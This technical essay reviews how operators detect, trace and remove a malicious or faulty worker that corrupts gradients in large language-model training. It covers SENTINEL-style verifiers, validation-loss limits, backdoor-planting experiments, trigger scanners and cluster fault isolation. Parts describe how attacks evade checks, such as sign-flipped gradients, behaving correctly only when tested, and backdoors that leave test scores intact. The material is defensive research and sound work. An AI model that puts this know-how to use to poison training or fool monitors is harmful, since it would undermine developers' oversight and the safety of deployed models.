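Some tools for stabilizing the training of large models also use history, but with less overhead. *ZClip* (2025) compares the gradient norm with its own running mean and variance, and *GNMR* (2026) compares the norm for each part of the model with that part's historical average. Both can detect a sudden change, but neither compares workers.

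### SENTINEL

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan et al., 2026) reports one of the few detailed tests on language models. It studies decentralised training, in which strangers contribute computers over the internet. The model is split into pipeline stages, and several workers run each stage. The system checks the activations that stages pass forward and the gradients they pass back. It doesn't check the weight gradients that workers average in the all-reduce, and relies on the robust averaging methods already described to protect those. The results are therefore direct evidence about tampering inside a pipeline, but only indirect evidence about a worker that corrupts its contribution to the average.

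Trusted machines called *verifiers* sit between stages, and all the traffic passes through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations from its $d$ workers,

$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_{t,r},$$

where $h_{t,r}$ is the activation vector from worker $r$. It does the same for the gradients passed back. In the main test, $\beta$ was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the reference mostly reflected the last five to ten steps.

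The verifier measures the distance between each worker's vector and the running average in four ways. The first is the average absolute difference between entries. The second is the squared difference after rescaling both vectors to the same mean and spread. The third is the share of entries with opposite signs. The fourth, the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, compares how the values are distributed after projecting them onto random directions.

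Each distance has its own adaptive threshold. From the past 100 steps, the verifier takes the median $q_2$ and the quartiles $q_1$ and $q_3$ of distances it considered normal. It flags a worker if any distance $\Gamma$ satisfies

$$\lvert\Gamma-q_2\rvert \ge k\,(q_3-q_1),$$

and it adjusts $k$ to keep false alarms near a chosen rate. A worker that accumulates five violations is out, and an extreme one leads to an immediate ban. After 100 clean steps in a row, the count drops by one. While a worker is under suspicion, the verifier replaces the affected gradients with the running average, so training continues. If it flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it assumes that the data have changed and ignores the alarm.

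The violation count makes wrongful bans much rarer than false alarms. If honest workers triggered independent false alarms 0.1% of the time, a job with 1,000 workers would flag an average of one honest worker per step but ban one only about every 10,000 steps.

Dolatabadi and colleagues used only honest workers for the first 1,000 steps, to establish normal values. Honest workers also ran the first layer and the last two throughout. The main test trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, with eight workers per stage. At each stage open to attack, two of the eight workers were malicious.

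SENTINEL caught every malicious worker in 11 of 12 tests of activation tampering and 92% of them in the other, usually within about seven steps. Validation loss ended between 3.81 and 3.84, compared with 3.82 in clean training. Without verification, some of the same attacks raised it above 7.

In the 12 gradient tests, SENTINEL caught every malicious worker in five and 75–79% in three more, where detection took between 100 and 230 steps on average. It caught none in the remaining four, where the attacks changed only the signs of gradient values. Validation loss in those four tests ended between 3.89 and 3.99, about the same as without SENTINEL.

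The earlier example suggests why changed signs are hard to detect. If one of the 1,000 workers reversed its whole gradient, its squared distance to each of the others would rise only from about 1,000 to 1,002. The rise is small because nearly all of the gradient is noise, and reversed noise looks like any other noise.

### Larger models and the value of a running average

Dolatabadi and colleagues also mixed different kinds of tampering in the same run and tried other models. In the tests below, three of every eight workers at the affected stages were malicious, except in the longer run, where half were. *Precision* is the share of banned workers that were malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious workers that the system banned.

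| Test | Precision | Recall | Validation loss (clean run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, 128 workers | 84% | 92% | 3.83 (3.82) |
| Same model size, 30,000 steps | 76% | 86% | 3.36 (3.35) |
| 0.4B mixture of experts | 74% | 92% | 3.62 (3.63) |
| 1B mixture of experts | 95% | 97% | 3.42 (3.39) |
| 4B model, 176 workers | 95% | 69% | 3.71 (3.67) |

Recall was lowest for the largest model, although one model isn't enough to establish a trend. In separate tests on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught every malicious worker for six of eight kinds of tampering. It caught none of the workers that added noise to activations or gradients, and validation loss ended at 3.74 and 3.81, compared with 3.72 in clean training. It caught every worker that sent outdated activations, but five of every eight workers it banned in that test were honest.

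In another test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 128 separate cloud machines for 2,500 steps. SENTINEL banned no honest workers and caught two-thirds of the malicious ones when they tampered with both activations and gradients. Training did not diverge with SENTINEL, but it broke down without verification.

One experiment tested whether the verifier needed the running average. When it compared each worker only with the current average, it still caught every malicious worker, but it banned about three honest workers for each malicious one. Validation loss was 6.25, compared with 3.83 for the normal system. With only eight workers per stage, the current average is noisy, and malicious workers make up a good part of it. The average would be steadier with hundreds of workers, so this result may not hold for larger groups.

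SENTINEL's memory also differs from the kind Karimireddy and colleagues recommend. It records what is normal for a stage and how often each worker has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't add up an individual worker's deviations. A small bias that never crosses the threshold therefore looks no more suspicious after 10,000 steps than after one. SENTINEL did catch every malicious worker in a test where the attacker knew the method and drifted steadily towards a target, which is encouraging but covers only one strategy.

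### Does undetected mean harmless?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that malicious workers who escape detection have a negligible effect on convergence. Across more than 75 test settings, SENTINEL generally caught the attacks that did the most damage when nothing stopped them. They also present a theorem that undetected workers can move the final result by at most an amount proportional to the detection threshold.

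"Negligible" understates some of the results. The four undetected sign changes raised validation loss by 0.07 to 0.17, which makes perplexity about 8–18% higher, far above the 1% difference that Tyagi and colleagues counted as a change.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that if a worker changes its vector by at most $\varepsilon$, the measured distance changes by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$, so sufficiently small changes pass the test. The theorem's limit on every change that passes doesn't follow from this. For example, a test that measured only a vector's length would meet the same condition, since a small change to a vector can only slightly change its length. But that test would miss a reversed vector, which has the same length even though it differs from the original by twice that length. The undetected sign changes in the main test suggest that SENTINEL's distances have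 this problem in practice.

Even if the limit held, it might not be small, because it depends on how much later layers can amplify a wrong activation. If each of 15 later stages could amplify it by a factor of 1.5, the total amplification would be more than 400-fold. The researchers describe their bounds as a way to connect detection with training rather than as tight estimates. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler optimizer than the AdamW used in the experiments.

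The method from Allen-Zhu and colleagues supports a similar claim more firmly. It directly limits how far each worker's summed gradients can be from the reference, so a worker that passes has contributed only a limited deviation over that window. They prove that, under the assumptions above, the remaining malicious workers don't significantly slow convergence.

But both results are about convergence to a point where the gradient of the average loss is small. A model can reach such a point and still behave badly on rare inputs. An attack that raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million would raise the average by only 0.00001. Dolatabadi and colleagues focus on disrupted training and leave backdoors out of scope, and Karimireddy and colleagues also treat backdoors as a separate problem. Neither result rules out an undetected worker planting a particular behaviour.

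### One malicious worker among thousands

None of these experiments involved a frontier-scale run with only one malicious worker among thousands. SENTINEL's tests had at most 16 workers per stage, and a quarter to half of them were malicious where attacks were possible. Karimireddy and colleagues used small image models with 16 or 25 workers.

A lone attacker among 1,000 workers would supply only 0.1% of the average, whereas two malicious workers out of eight supply a quarter. To shift the average as far, the lone worker would need an error about 250 times larger, which even a simple test would probably catch. The sign changes that SENTINEL missed would therefore do far less general damage if they came from one worker. The reference would also be more reliable, because nearly every worker contributing to it would be honest. It is unclear how much this protects against a targeted change, which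 may need much less influence than a visible rise in loss.

SENTINEL's trusted components would be harder to arrange in a company's own cluster. In decentralised training, the owner can begin with a few machines of its own and let strangers join later. A company that already owns every machine has no obvious reason to trust some more than others during the warm-up, and a corrupting worker present from the start could influence what counts as normal. The verifiers would also have to handle all the traffic between stages at data-centre network speed. The SENTINEL experiments on separate machines ran the verifiers on ordinary processors and compressed the traffic by 96%.

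False accusations would probably be the biggest problem. SENTINEL banned no honest workers in most tests with one kind of tampering, but in the test that mixed several kinds on 128 workers, it banned 7 of the 89 honest workers, going by the reported percentages. In a job with 1,000 workers, one of them malicious, a similar system that wrongly banned 3% of honest workers would ban about 30 of them, along with the malicious one if it always caught it.

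## Would validation loss and test scores reveal the damage?

Even when operators can't tell which worker is sending wrong gradients, they can test the resulting model. Validation loss is a fairly good measure of general damage, which an attacker might cause to waste a competitor's training budget, but it barely changes when an attacker plants a backdoor.

### Why an average hides rare damage

If an attack raises the loss by $\Delta$ on a fraction $f$ of the validation inputs and changes nothing else, the average rises by $f\Delta$. Suppose the attack affects one input in a million and raises the loss there by 5, so the model gives the right token about 150 times less probability than before. The average moves by

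$$0.000001 \times 5 = 0.000005.$$

An attack that raised the loss by only 0.05 on every input would move the average 10,000 times as far.

Most validation sets wouldn't show even the 0.000005 change. A set of 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of containing an affected input, and if it contains none, the measured change is zero. A larger validation set doesn't help if the trigger never occurs in ordinary text.

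Test scores have the same weakness, since they average over questions that almost certainly don't contain the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that poisoned models are inherently hard to detect because they behave normally under almost all conditions.

### How much honest runs differ

Operators can recognise general damage only if they know what the loss should have been. Developers often predict it with *scaling laws*, formulas they fit to small models and extrapolate to the large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used this method to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would score on 30 tests. On four of them, including the general-knowledge exam MMLU, the predictions were off by about 2–3% of the score. A model predicted to score 60% could therefore score more than a percentage point lower without being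 damaged.

Earlier runs are usually a weaker reference because developers change the data, architecture or settings between models. The best reference would be a second, clean run of the same model, but that costs as much as the first. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) relies on single runs because of the cost, even for models with 1.6 billion parameters.

Researchers have repeated smaller runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, produced nearly as much variation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports less variation for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three separate samples of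 a billion tokens, with a standard deviation between 0.00021 and 0.00318, depending on the batch size and other settings.

How much worse than these clean runs would a suspect run have to be? If the $n$ clean runs have a standard deviation of $s$, a new clean run should fall within

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}$$

of their average 95% of the time, where $t$ is a factor that grows when there are few runs to learn from. The limit is about $3s$ with five clean runs and $5s$ with three.

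| Clean runs | Standard deviation of the loss | Rise that would stand out | Equivalent rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M parameters, five runs | 0.0082 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 1.5B, batch size 32, three runs | 0.00021 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1.5B, batch size 64, three runs | 0.00075 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1.5B, batch size 256, three runs | 0.00318 | 0.016 | 1.6% |

An operator of a very large run has no such repeats and must also allow for errors in the predicted loss. If a scaling law could predict the K2-Horizon flagship's first-phase loss of 0.88 to within 1%, any rise below 0.009 could be a prediction error. The operator would therefore probably notice general harm only if it raised the loss by at least about 0.01, or perplexity by 1%, and the rise would have to be larger if the prediction were poor.

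By this standard, validation loss is a useful check against sabotage. An operator with a good reference loss would have noticed even the sign changes that SENTINEL missed. But the reference is less reliable if the corrupting worker also took part in the small runs used to fit the scaling law, because the predicted loss may then already include some of the damage.

Test scores are less sensitive to damage than validation loss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model whose average scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. By the same formula, a fourth run would have to score about 1.25 points below their average to stand out. On one grammar test, the three runs differed by 1.6 points.

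Scores on small tests are much noisier. The mathematics exam AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds over three points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), researchers ran nine finished models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, and the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Fine-tuning adds more noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed of one fine-tuning recipe changed the score by roughly twice the 3.4-point sampling error of the 1,000-question benchmark.

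Operators can estimate some of this noise without repeating the run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models with different starting weights or data orders. The tests whose scores varied most between these models were largely the same ones whose scores varied most between the last few checkpoints of a single run. On one science test, a model's score ranged over 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints reduces the noise, so operators can detect a smaller drop.

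### Backdoors that left the scores intact

Two experiments from 2026 show that a malicious participant in training can plant a backdoor without a noticeable loss of performance. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four pipeline stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and could not see the prompts or the model's answers. The attacker wanted the model to answer harmful requests whenever they contained a trigger word.

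Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary of the company's own research, reports that an abrupt change to the attacker's stage caused a huge spike in validation loss. Another version of the attack left validation loss close to that of a clean run, and the model still learned the finance task. With the trigger, that model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful requests. The clean model also gave unsafe answers to about 20%, because fine-tuning itself weakened its safety training.

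The other experiment included checks designed to stop such attacks. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which participants keep their own data and send model updates to a server. The server rejected updates that lowered performance on ordinary tasks, and it tested whether each updated model would comply with harmful requests. These checks worked against simple attacks. But an attack designed to pass them, which needed only one participant, succeeded 80% of the time, with a detection rate of 7%.

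In both settings, the attacker had much more influence than one worker among thousands has in a large pre-training run. In the Gensyn experiment, the attacker controlled a quarter of the model's layers, and no honest worker held a copy of those layers to average with the attacker's. In Tang and colleagues' setting, each participant trains separately and then submits a whole model update, instead of contributing a small share of each step's average.

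Ersoy and colleagues also attacked post-training, the shorter phase in which developers adapt a finished base model, and assumed that the attacker knew the starting model and which layers it would control. In pre-training, the weights keep changing for hundreds of thousands of steps, and a backdoor that prevents refusals would also have to survive the later training that teaches the model to refuse. The results are therefore strong evidence that a model with good validation results can still have a backdoor, but weak evidence that one worker among thousands could plant one.

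Tang and colleagues' server had an advantage over an ordinary cluster because it could test each participant's update separately instead of only the combined model.

A backdoor can still have side effects that show up in tests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning on poisoned data. The models' average accuracy on four common tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of that of matching models fine-tuned without poison. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the score, while those that made the model negative about a topic or person raised it.

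Hughes and colleagues suggest that operators could use such a shift as a warning sign. The idea is promising, but the researchers could see the shift only because they had a clean version of each model. An operator who looked only for drops in the score would also miss the backdoors that raised it.

### Searching for a backdoor directly

Operators can do better by testing for the behaviour they fear. A safety test of harmful requests will catch an attack that weakens refusals generally. It would also have caught some of the less precise backdoors in *ToxScreen*, where two models that were supposed to comply only after the trigger also complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests without it. A more precise backdoor passes such a test unless the testers happen to use the trigger.

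The simplest way to find an unknown trigger is to try many candidates. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put it on the list, they inserted each candidate in the position where the real trigger worked, and they knew which behaviour to look for. Three methods that had to construct the trigger from scratch never found it, and instead produced strings that made the models misbehave for other reasons.

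False alarms were also common in some models. In one, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so it meant little that the real trigger ranked first.

Trying every trigger soon becomes impractical as triggers get longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible two-token triggers and $10^{25}$ five-token ones. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* has no trigger phrase and turns the model negative whenever the conversation concerns a particular person.

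*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to shorten the list without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the paper's scanner, developed at Microsoft, uses this to recover those examples. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and has it continue in 510 different ways. The resulting text often contains poisoned examples, including the trigger.

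The scanner then collects phrases that keep recurring and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. It looks for three signs of a real trigger: the model largely ignores it while processing the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would normally write. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

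The scanner worked on 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and on five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It didn't need the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to set off the backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. For the insecure code, the final check used software that finds security flaws, so the operator would need some idea of what harm to test for.

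Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, mainly with fixed trigger phrases. Triggers based on a topic seem much harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it.

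It is also unclear how well the scanner would work against a corrupting worker. The scanner depends on the model having memorised poisoned text, and a worker that sends wrong gradients may leave none to recover. Searching the job's official training data for poison would not help either, because that data would be clean.

Another approach looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary and puts one of the trigger's tokens first. The statistic needs no data and no suspicion that a backdoor exists. But attackers who prepared for the method evaded it in all 16 models of one test, and the backdoor still worked in all eight of those that Khilar checked. A second kind of preparation also defeated the ranking, although traces of the trigger remained in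 individual parts of the weights.

These results are better than one might expect from the findings of a large US government research programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises several years of competitions to find backdoors in many kinds of model. Weight analysis worked best on small models and became much less effective on large ones. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but the report calls large language models an unsolved challenge.

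Some people doubt that a general search for backdoors can ever work. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, and that models are full of harmless behaviours that look like backdoors. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has learned something very similar to a backdoor, so a search for arbitrary triggers would find many that don't matter.

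The argument about false alarms is convincing, and *ToxScreen* supports it. The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is too strong for the backdoors researchers have built, many of which leaked training examples, reacted to parts of the trigger or shifted a test score. Hiding such traces can weaken the attack. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to behave like the original on ordinary inputs, backdoors meant to bypass refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without that training. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative mostly survived the training in the smaller models.

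Inspecting a model's internal activity can detect a backdoor very accurately once the trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports separating triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger and used it to find the relevant features. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger. These classifiers scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing.

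Results vary widely between detection methods when the trigger is more complex. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a model that misbehaved only if the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The paper's own method detected the triggered prompts almost perfectly, while two standard methods did little better than chance. Such detectors could block a backdoor when somebody tries to use it, but they can't show before release that a model has one unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

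## Can operators identify and remove the right node?

After an alarm, operators have to find the machine that caused it and remove it from the job. For defective chips, they already rerun the training step, test the hardware, replay the job on parts of the cluster, and replace the suspect machine with a spare. A corrupting worker can behave correctly whenever somebody tests it, which defeats several of these measures but not all.

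### Rerunning the step

The quickest test is to repeat the latest step, as Altenbernd and Wiesner's detector does. NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine* documents a more elaborate version in Megatron. The training code passes a result, such as the loss, to a function that checks it against a given rule, such as rejecting NaN values or sudden spikes. If the result fails the check, the job repeats the forward and backward passes on the same GPUs before it updates the weights. If it gets the same result again, the job saves a checkpoint, exits and repeats the step on a different GPU.

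| Rerun on the same GPU | Rerun on a different GPU | Megatron's verdict | How a corrupting worker could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different result | Not needed | Transient error | It sends the correct result the second time |
| Same result | Different result | Persistent error | It repeats the wrong result |
| Same result | Same result | Correct result | Every machine runs the same altered software |

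Megatron can rerun only the current step. By the time a wrong gradient makes the loss spike, the error is already in the weights, so every GPU will reproduce the spike when the job reruns the step. Megatron would classify the result as correct, and engineers would probably start looking for bad data or a software bug. NVIDIA acknowledges that the mechanism misses errors from earlier steps and plans to add reruns of several steps.

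### Testing the hardware and dividing the cluster

Wan and colleagues describe the later stages at ByteDance, where the ByteRobust system handles most of them automatically. Over three months, the company recorded 55,365 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. In 39,687 of them, an error message or similar sign pointed to the cause. Another 9,582 were deliberate restarts to change code or data. The remaining 6,096 were *implicit failures*, which gave no clear sign of where the fault was. About 90% of those were hung jobs, and only 148 involved NaN values. A job that finished normally with subtly wrong weights would not appear in these figures.

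When a job produces NaN values and no machine is obviously at fault, ByteRobust stops it and tests the hardware. It runs the manufacturer's diagnostics, and then each machine performs one training step of a reference model with fixed weights and inputs. ByteRobust compares the results bit by bit and removes any machine whose result is wrong. If every machine passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the problem returns, it reverts recent code changes. If that also fails, it replays the job on parts of the cluster.

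Across 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, ByteRobust resolved 32.5% of failures by removing a machine that its live checks had flagged, 22.7% by restarting and 9.2% by reverting code. Only 1.2% required the replay. Restarting and reverting code before trying the replay makes sense for ordinary failures, but a corrupting worker that passed the diagnostics would stay in the job through both steps. If the symptoms stopped in the meantime, ByteRobust would never run the replay.

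The replay can find a faulty machine in two rounds. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, ByteRobust first forms six groups of four consecutive machines, and each group runs a smaller version of the job. If machine 13 is faulty, the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second round, each group contains four machines spaced six apart, so the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only machine in both failing groups.

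This works only if the fault shows up in both rounds. If it shows up in 10% of replays, the chance of catching it in both rounds is 1%, and repeating each round ten times raises that to only about 42%. The method also assumes a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent corruption. With two faulty machines, the rounds can leave up to four suspects.

Some hardware faults take much longer to find. Engineers at ByteDance needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the machines responsible for one GPU fault, which affected only certain types of data and did not recur reliably. The manufacturer's diagnostics caught about 70% of silent corruption cases in Wan and colleagues' experience, but only two of eight faulty machines in a test by Lei and colleagues.

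Meta had similar trouble on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports 37 interruptions from numerical problems, including silent corruption. Engineers traced them to seven machines, an average of about five interruptions each. The investigations took between several hours and several days.

In one of these cases, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers looked up which server handled that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. A wrong gradient would seldom be so easy to trace. In a job with many copies of the model, one server in each copy computes gradients for the same parameters, so the location of the damage would only narrow the search to those servers. An error spread across many parameters would be even harder to trace.

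### Faults that come and go

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard synthetic tests, which run artificial calculations at full load, miss more than 60% of such devices. The tests miss them because many faults appear only in particular calculations or with particular numbers. One GPU multiplied 32-bit matrices correctly except when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Temperatures, clock speeds and hardware error counters looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs.

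A test before deployment isn't enough either, because only 25% of the confirmed faults appeared at that stage, while 40% appeared after about a year of use.

Intermittent faults can mislead engineers who just rerun the job. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, but the third and fourth went normally. It spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps. A software bug would normally appear at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected nodes offline to confirm that a GPU was defective.

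This pattern complicates the simplest way to find a bad node, which is to swap machines and see whether the problem goes away. Kambli's *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, a guide from the cloud provider Crusoe, recommends swapping one node at a time and gives the example of a 23-node job that goes wrong whenever it includes one particular node. But if the job went wrong only 60% of the time, roughly as in the ByteDance case, an engineer who removed a healthy node by mistake would have a 6% chance of seeing three clean runs in a row and concluding that the problem was solved.

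Most faults in this situation would be harder to catch than that one. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had triggered alarms, the share of replays with a wrong result ranged from 100% on some GPUs to 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, on others. Even for a GPU that visibly disturbs the loss in 0.01% of attempts, they estimate that searching by replay alone would use about as much compute as three full training runs.

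The SDCHunter system replays the job in two stages. The first stage divides the model copies into two halves and gives both halves the same data, so that every copy has a counterpart doing identical work. The system hashes the values that pass between pipeline stages and compares the hashes between counterparts. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which copy is wrong, a third copy on spare machines repeats the work. Operators then remove the suspect group and resume training, usually within an hour of isolating it.

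The second stage takes place offline. The suspect group and a healthy group repeat the problematic step, and SDCHunter compares their results layer by layer. The first mismatch identifies the defective GPU, again in under an hour.

All of this requires deterministic training, so ByteDance fixes details that normally vary, such as the order in which the network adds up gradients. A different order changes the rounding, which would look like a fault. The fixed settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

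SDCHunter has helped to resolve 40 incidents at ByteDance. On production cases, it found all the defective GPUs, while hardware tools found 30% and monitoring the loss and gradient norm found 25%. This comparison seems to include only the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had already detected, which makes its perfect score less impressive. When Zheng and colleagues inserted errors themselves, SDCHunter found 91% of them, while monitoring the loss found 16% and monitoring the gradient norm found 17%.

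### Removing a whole group

Operators can act before they identify the exact machine. Wan and colleagues prioritize fast isolation over exact diagnosis because thousands of GPUs may sit idle while engineers search for the faulty one. When a job hangs or slows down, their system, ByteRobust, compares what the software on each machine is doing, looks for outliers, and removes the whole parallel group that the outliers share.

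In a job with 9,600 GPUs, a typical pipeline group has eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty, but the whole group makes up less than 1% of the cluster. In one incident, ByteRobust removed six machines and training continued on replacements. Engineers then spent several days testing the six and found defects in two of them.

ByteRobust keeps spare machines ready with the necessary software installed. It calculates how many it needs from an estimate of how often machines fail, assuming that they fail independently. This method gave four spares for a job with 1,024 machines, so replacing a group of eight would mean waiting for four more.

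Some systems avoid the wait by continuing without the missing machines. In the run that *Gemini 2.5* describes, losing part of the cluster interrupted training for tens of seconds, and it then continued at about 97% of its normal speed. Meta's 100,000-GPU system takes only the affected copy of the model offline while the others keep training.

Removing a whole group works just as well against a corrupting worker, provided that the worker is in the group. It also helps when the evidence points to the wrong machine. In a pipeline, a wrong activation from one worker can make the next worker's output look abnormal, and removing the whole pipeline removes both workers. *SCOUT* similarly handles machines in pairs when only two do the same job. If they disagree, it reports both and lets the operator exclude them together.

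An operator could tolerate several mistakes, because removing ten groups of eight machines from a 9,600-GPU job would take away less than 7% of its capacity. Deciding what to do with the machines afterwards is harder. Most of them are healthy and expensive, so the operator will want to return those that pass the tests to service, and a corrupting worker may well be among them.

### A worker that passes the tests

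Unlike a defective chip, a corrupting worker can choose to send wrong gradients during training and correct ones during a test. It could often tell the two apart, because a reference model with fixed inputs doesn't look like the real job, and even an exact replay repeats data that the workers have already processed.

SDCHunter's first stage would fail against such a worker. If the worker calculated everything correctly during the replay, its results would match its counterpart's. ByteRobust's two rounds would find no failing group for the same reason.

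*SCOUT* repeats selected calculations during the live job, which preserves the temperature and memory load that can trigger a hardware fault. It gives identical inputs to all the machines that do the same job, compares hashes of their outputs, and accepts the majority answer. Checking one layer of a 50-layer model with three versions of the input every 20 steps adds an estimated 0.3% overhead. But SCOUT runs these checks separately from the calculations that update the model, so a worker that passes them may still have sent an incorrect gradient.

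SCOUT assumes that each machine reports one value and that most machines are healthy. The paper states that this method is not *Byzantine agreement*, a procedure designed to work even if some participants lie. The assumptions are reasonable for faulty chips, which fail independently and rarely in the same way, but they are less safe if one attacker controls several machines.

The same problem affects every hardware diagnostic, because the chip in a compromised machine may work perfectly. A passed test shows only that the chip calculated correctly during the test, not who controls the machine or what its software sends at other times.

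### Using the first wrong result as evidence

The operator doesn't need to wait for a second error if there is a record of the first. If training is deterministic and the receivers store hashes of what each worker sent, as in the random spot checks described earlier, a healthy machine can recompute a suspicious gradient after an alarm and check it against the stored hash. If the suspect also repeats the step and its original gradient was corrupted, its new result can't match both the stored hash and the healthy machine's result.

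| What the suspect sends in the replay | Compared with its original record | Compared with a healthy machine |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong gradient | Match | Mismatch |
| The correct gradient | Mismatch | Match |

The job would again need the direct exchange of gradient slices, but the hashes take up little space. If each of 1,000 model copies receives a slice of every gradient, one 32-byte hash per slice comes to 32 megabytes per step. Keeping the hashes for the 250 steps between two K2-Horizon checkpoints would take 8 gigabytes.

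To use the record, engineers would restart from the last checkpoint before the alarm, run the same steps on trusted machines and look for the first step where a gradient doesn't match the record. At that step, only the corrupting worker's gradient differs. One step later, the gradients from all the workers will probably differ, because the original run applied the wrong update and the replay did not. A record that covered only the step with the loss spike could therefore miss the cause, as Megatron's rerun does.

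Repeating up to 250 steps on a full-size cluster takes a lot of compute. Engineers could recompute only some of the model copies if they had saved the averaged gradients, since those are enough to reconstruct the original weights at each step. But for a very large model, saving them would take far more space than saving hashes.

The device checksums in Google's replay system could serve a similar purpose if the system also keeps the checksums from the original step. However, they would be weaker evidence against an attacker if each device computed its own checksum.

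A mismatch between the record and a correct recomputation is good evidence that the worker sent a wrong gradient, even if nobody reproduces the error. It doesn't show whether a defective chip or a person was responsible. The operator can remove the node and keep it out without knowing the cause, and should be reluctant to return it just because it later passes a test. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the workload that triggered an alarm so that engineers can replay it when looking for rare faults. If an attack is possible, the node's software and access logs are also worth copying before anyone reinstalls the machine.

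### When replacing the machine is not enough

Even identifying the right node may not end an attack, because the attacker may have access to others. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports the best-known case of alleged sabotage during model training, in which ByteDance dismissed an intern for malicious interference. Unconfirmed social media posts claimed that the intern had inserted code and changed parameters on a group of GPU machines, and had attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing.

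ByteDance said that reports of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated, and that its large models were unaffected. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated computing resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August.

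If the allegations are accurate, replacing GPUs would not have solved the problem, because the intern could have changed the code on the replacements too. The operator would have had to revoke the intern's access and restore the code. The case is evidence about how an attacker may get in, but not about how well monitoring works, because the attack was less subtle than one a single corrupting worker might attempt.

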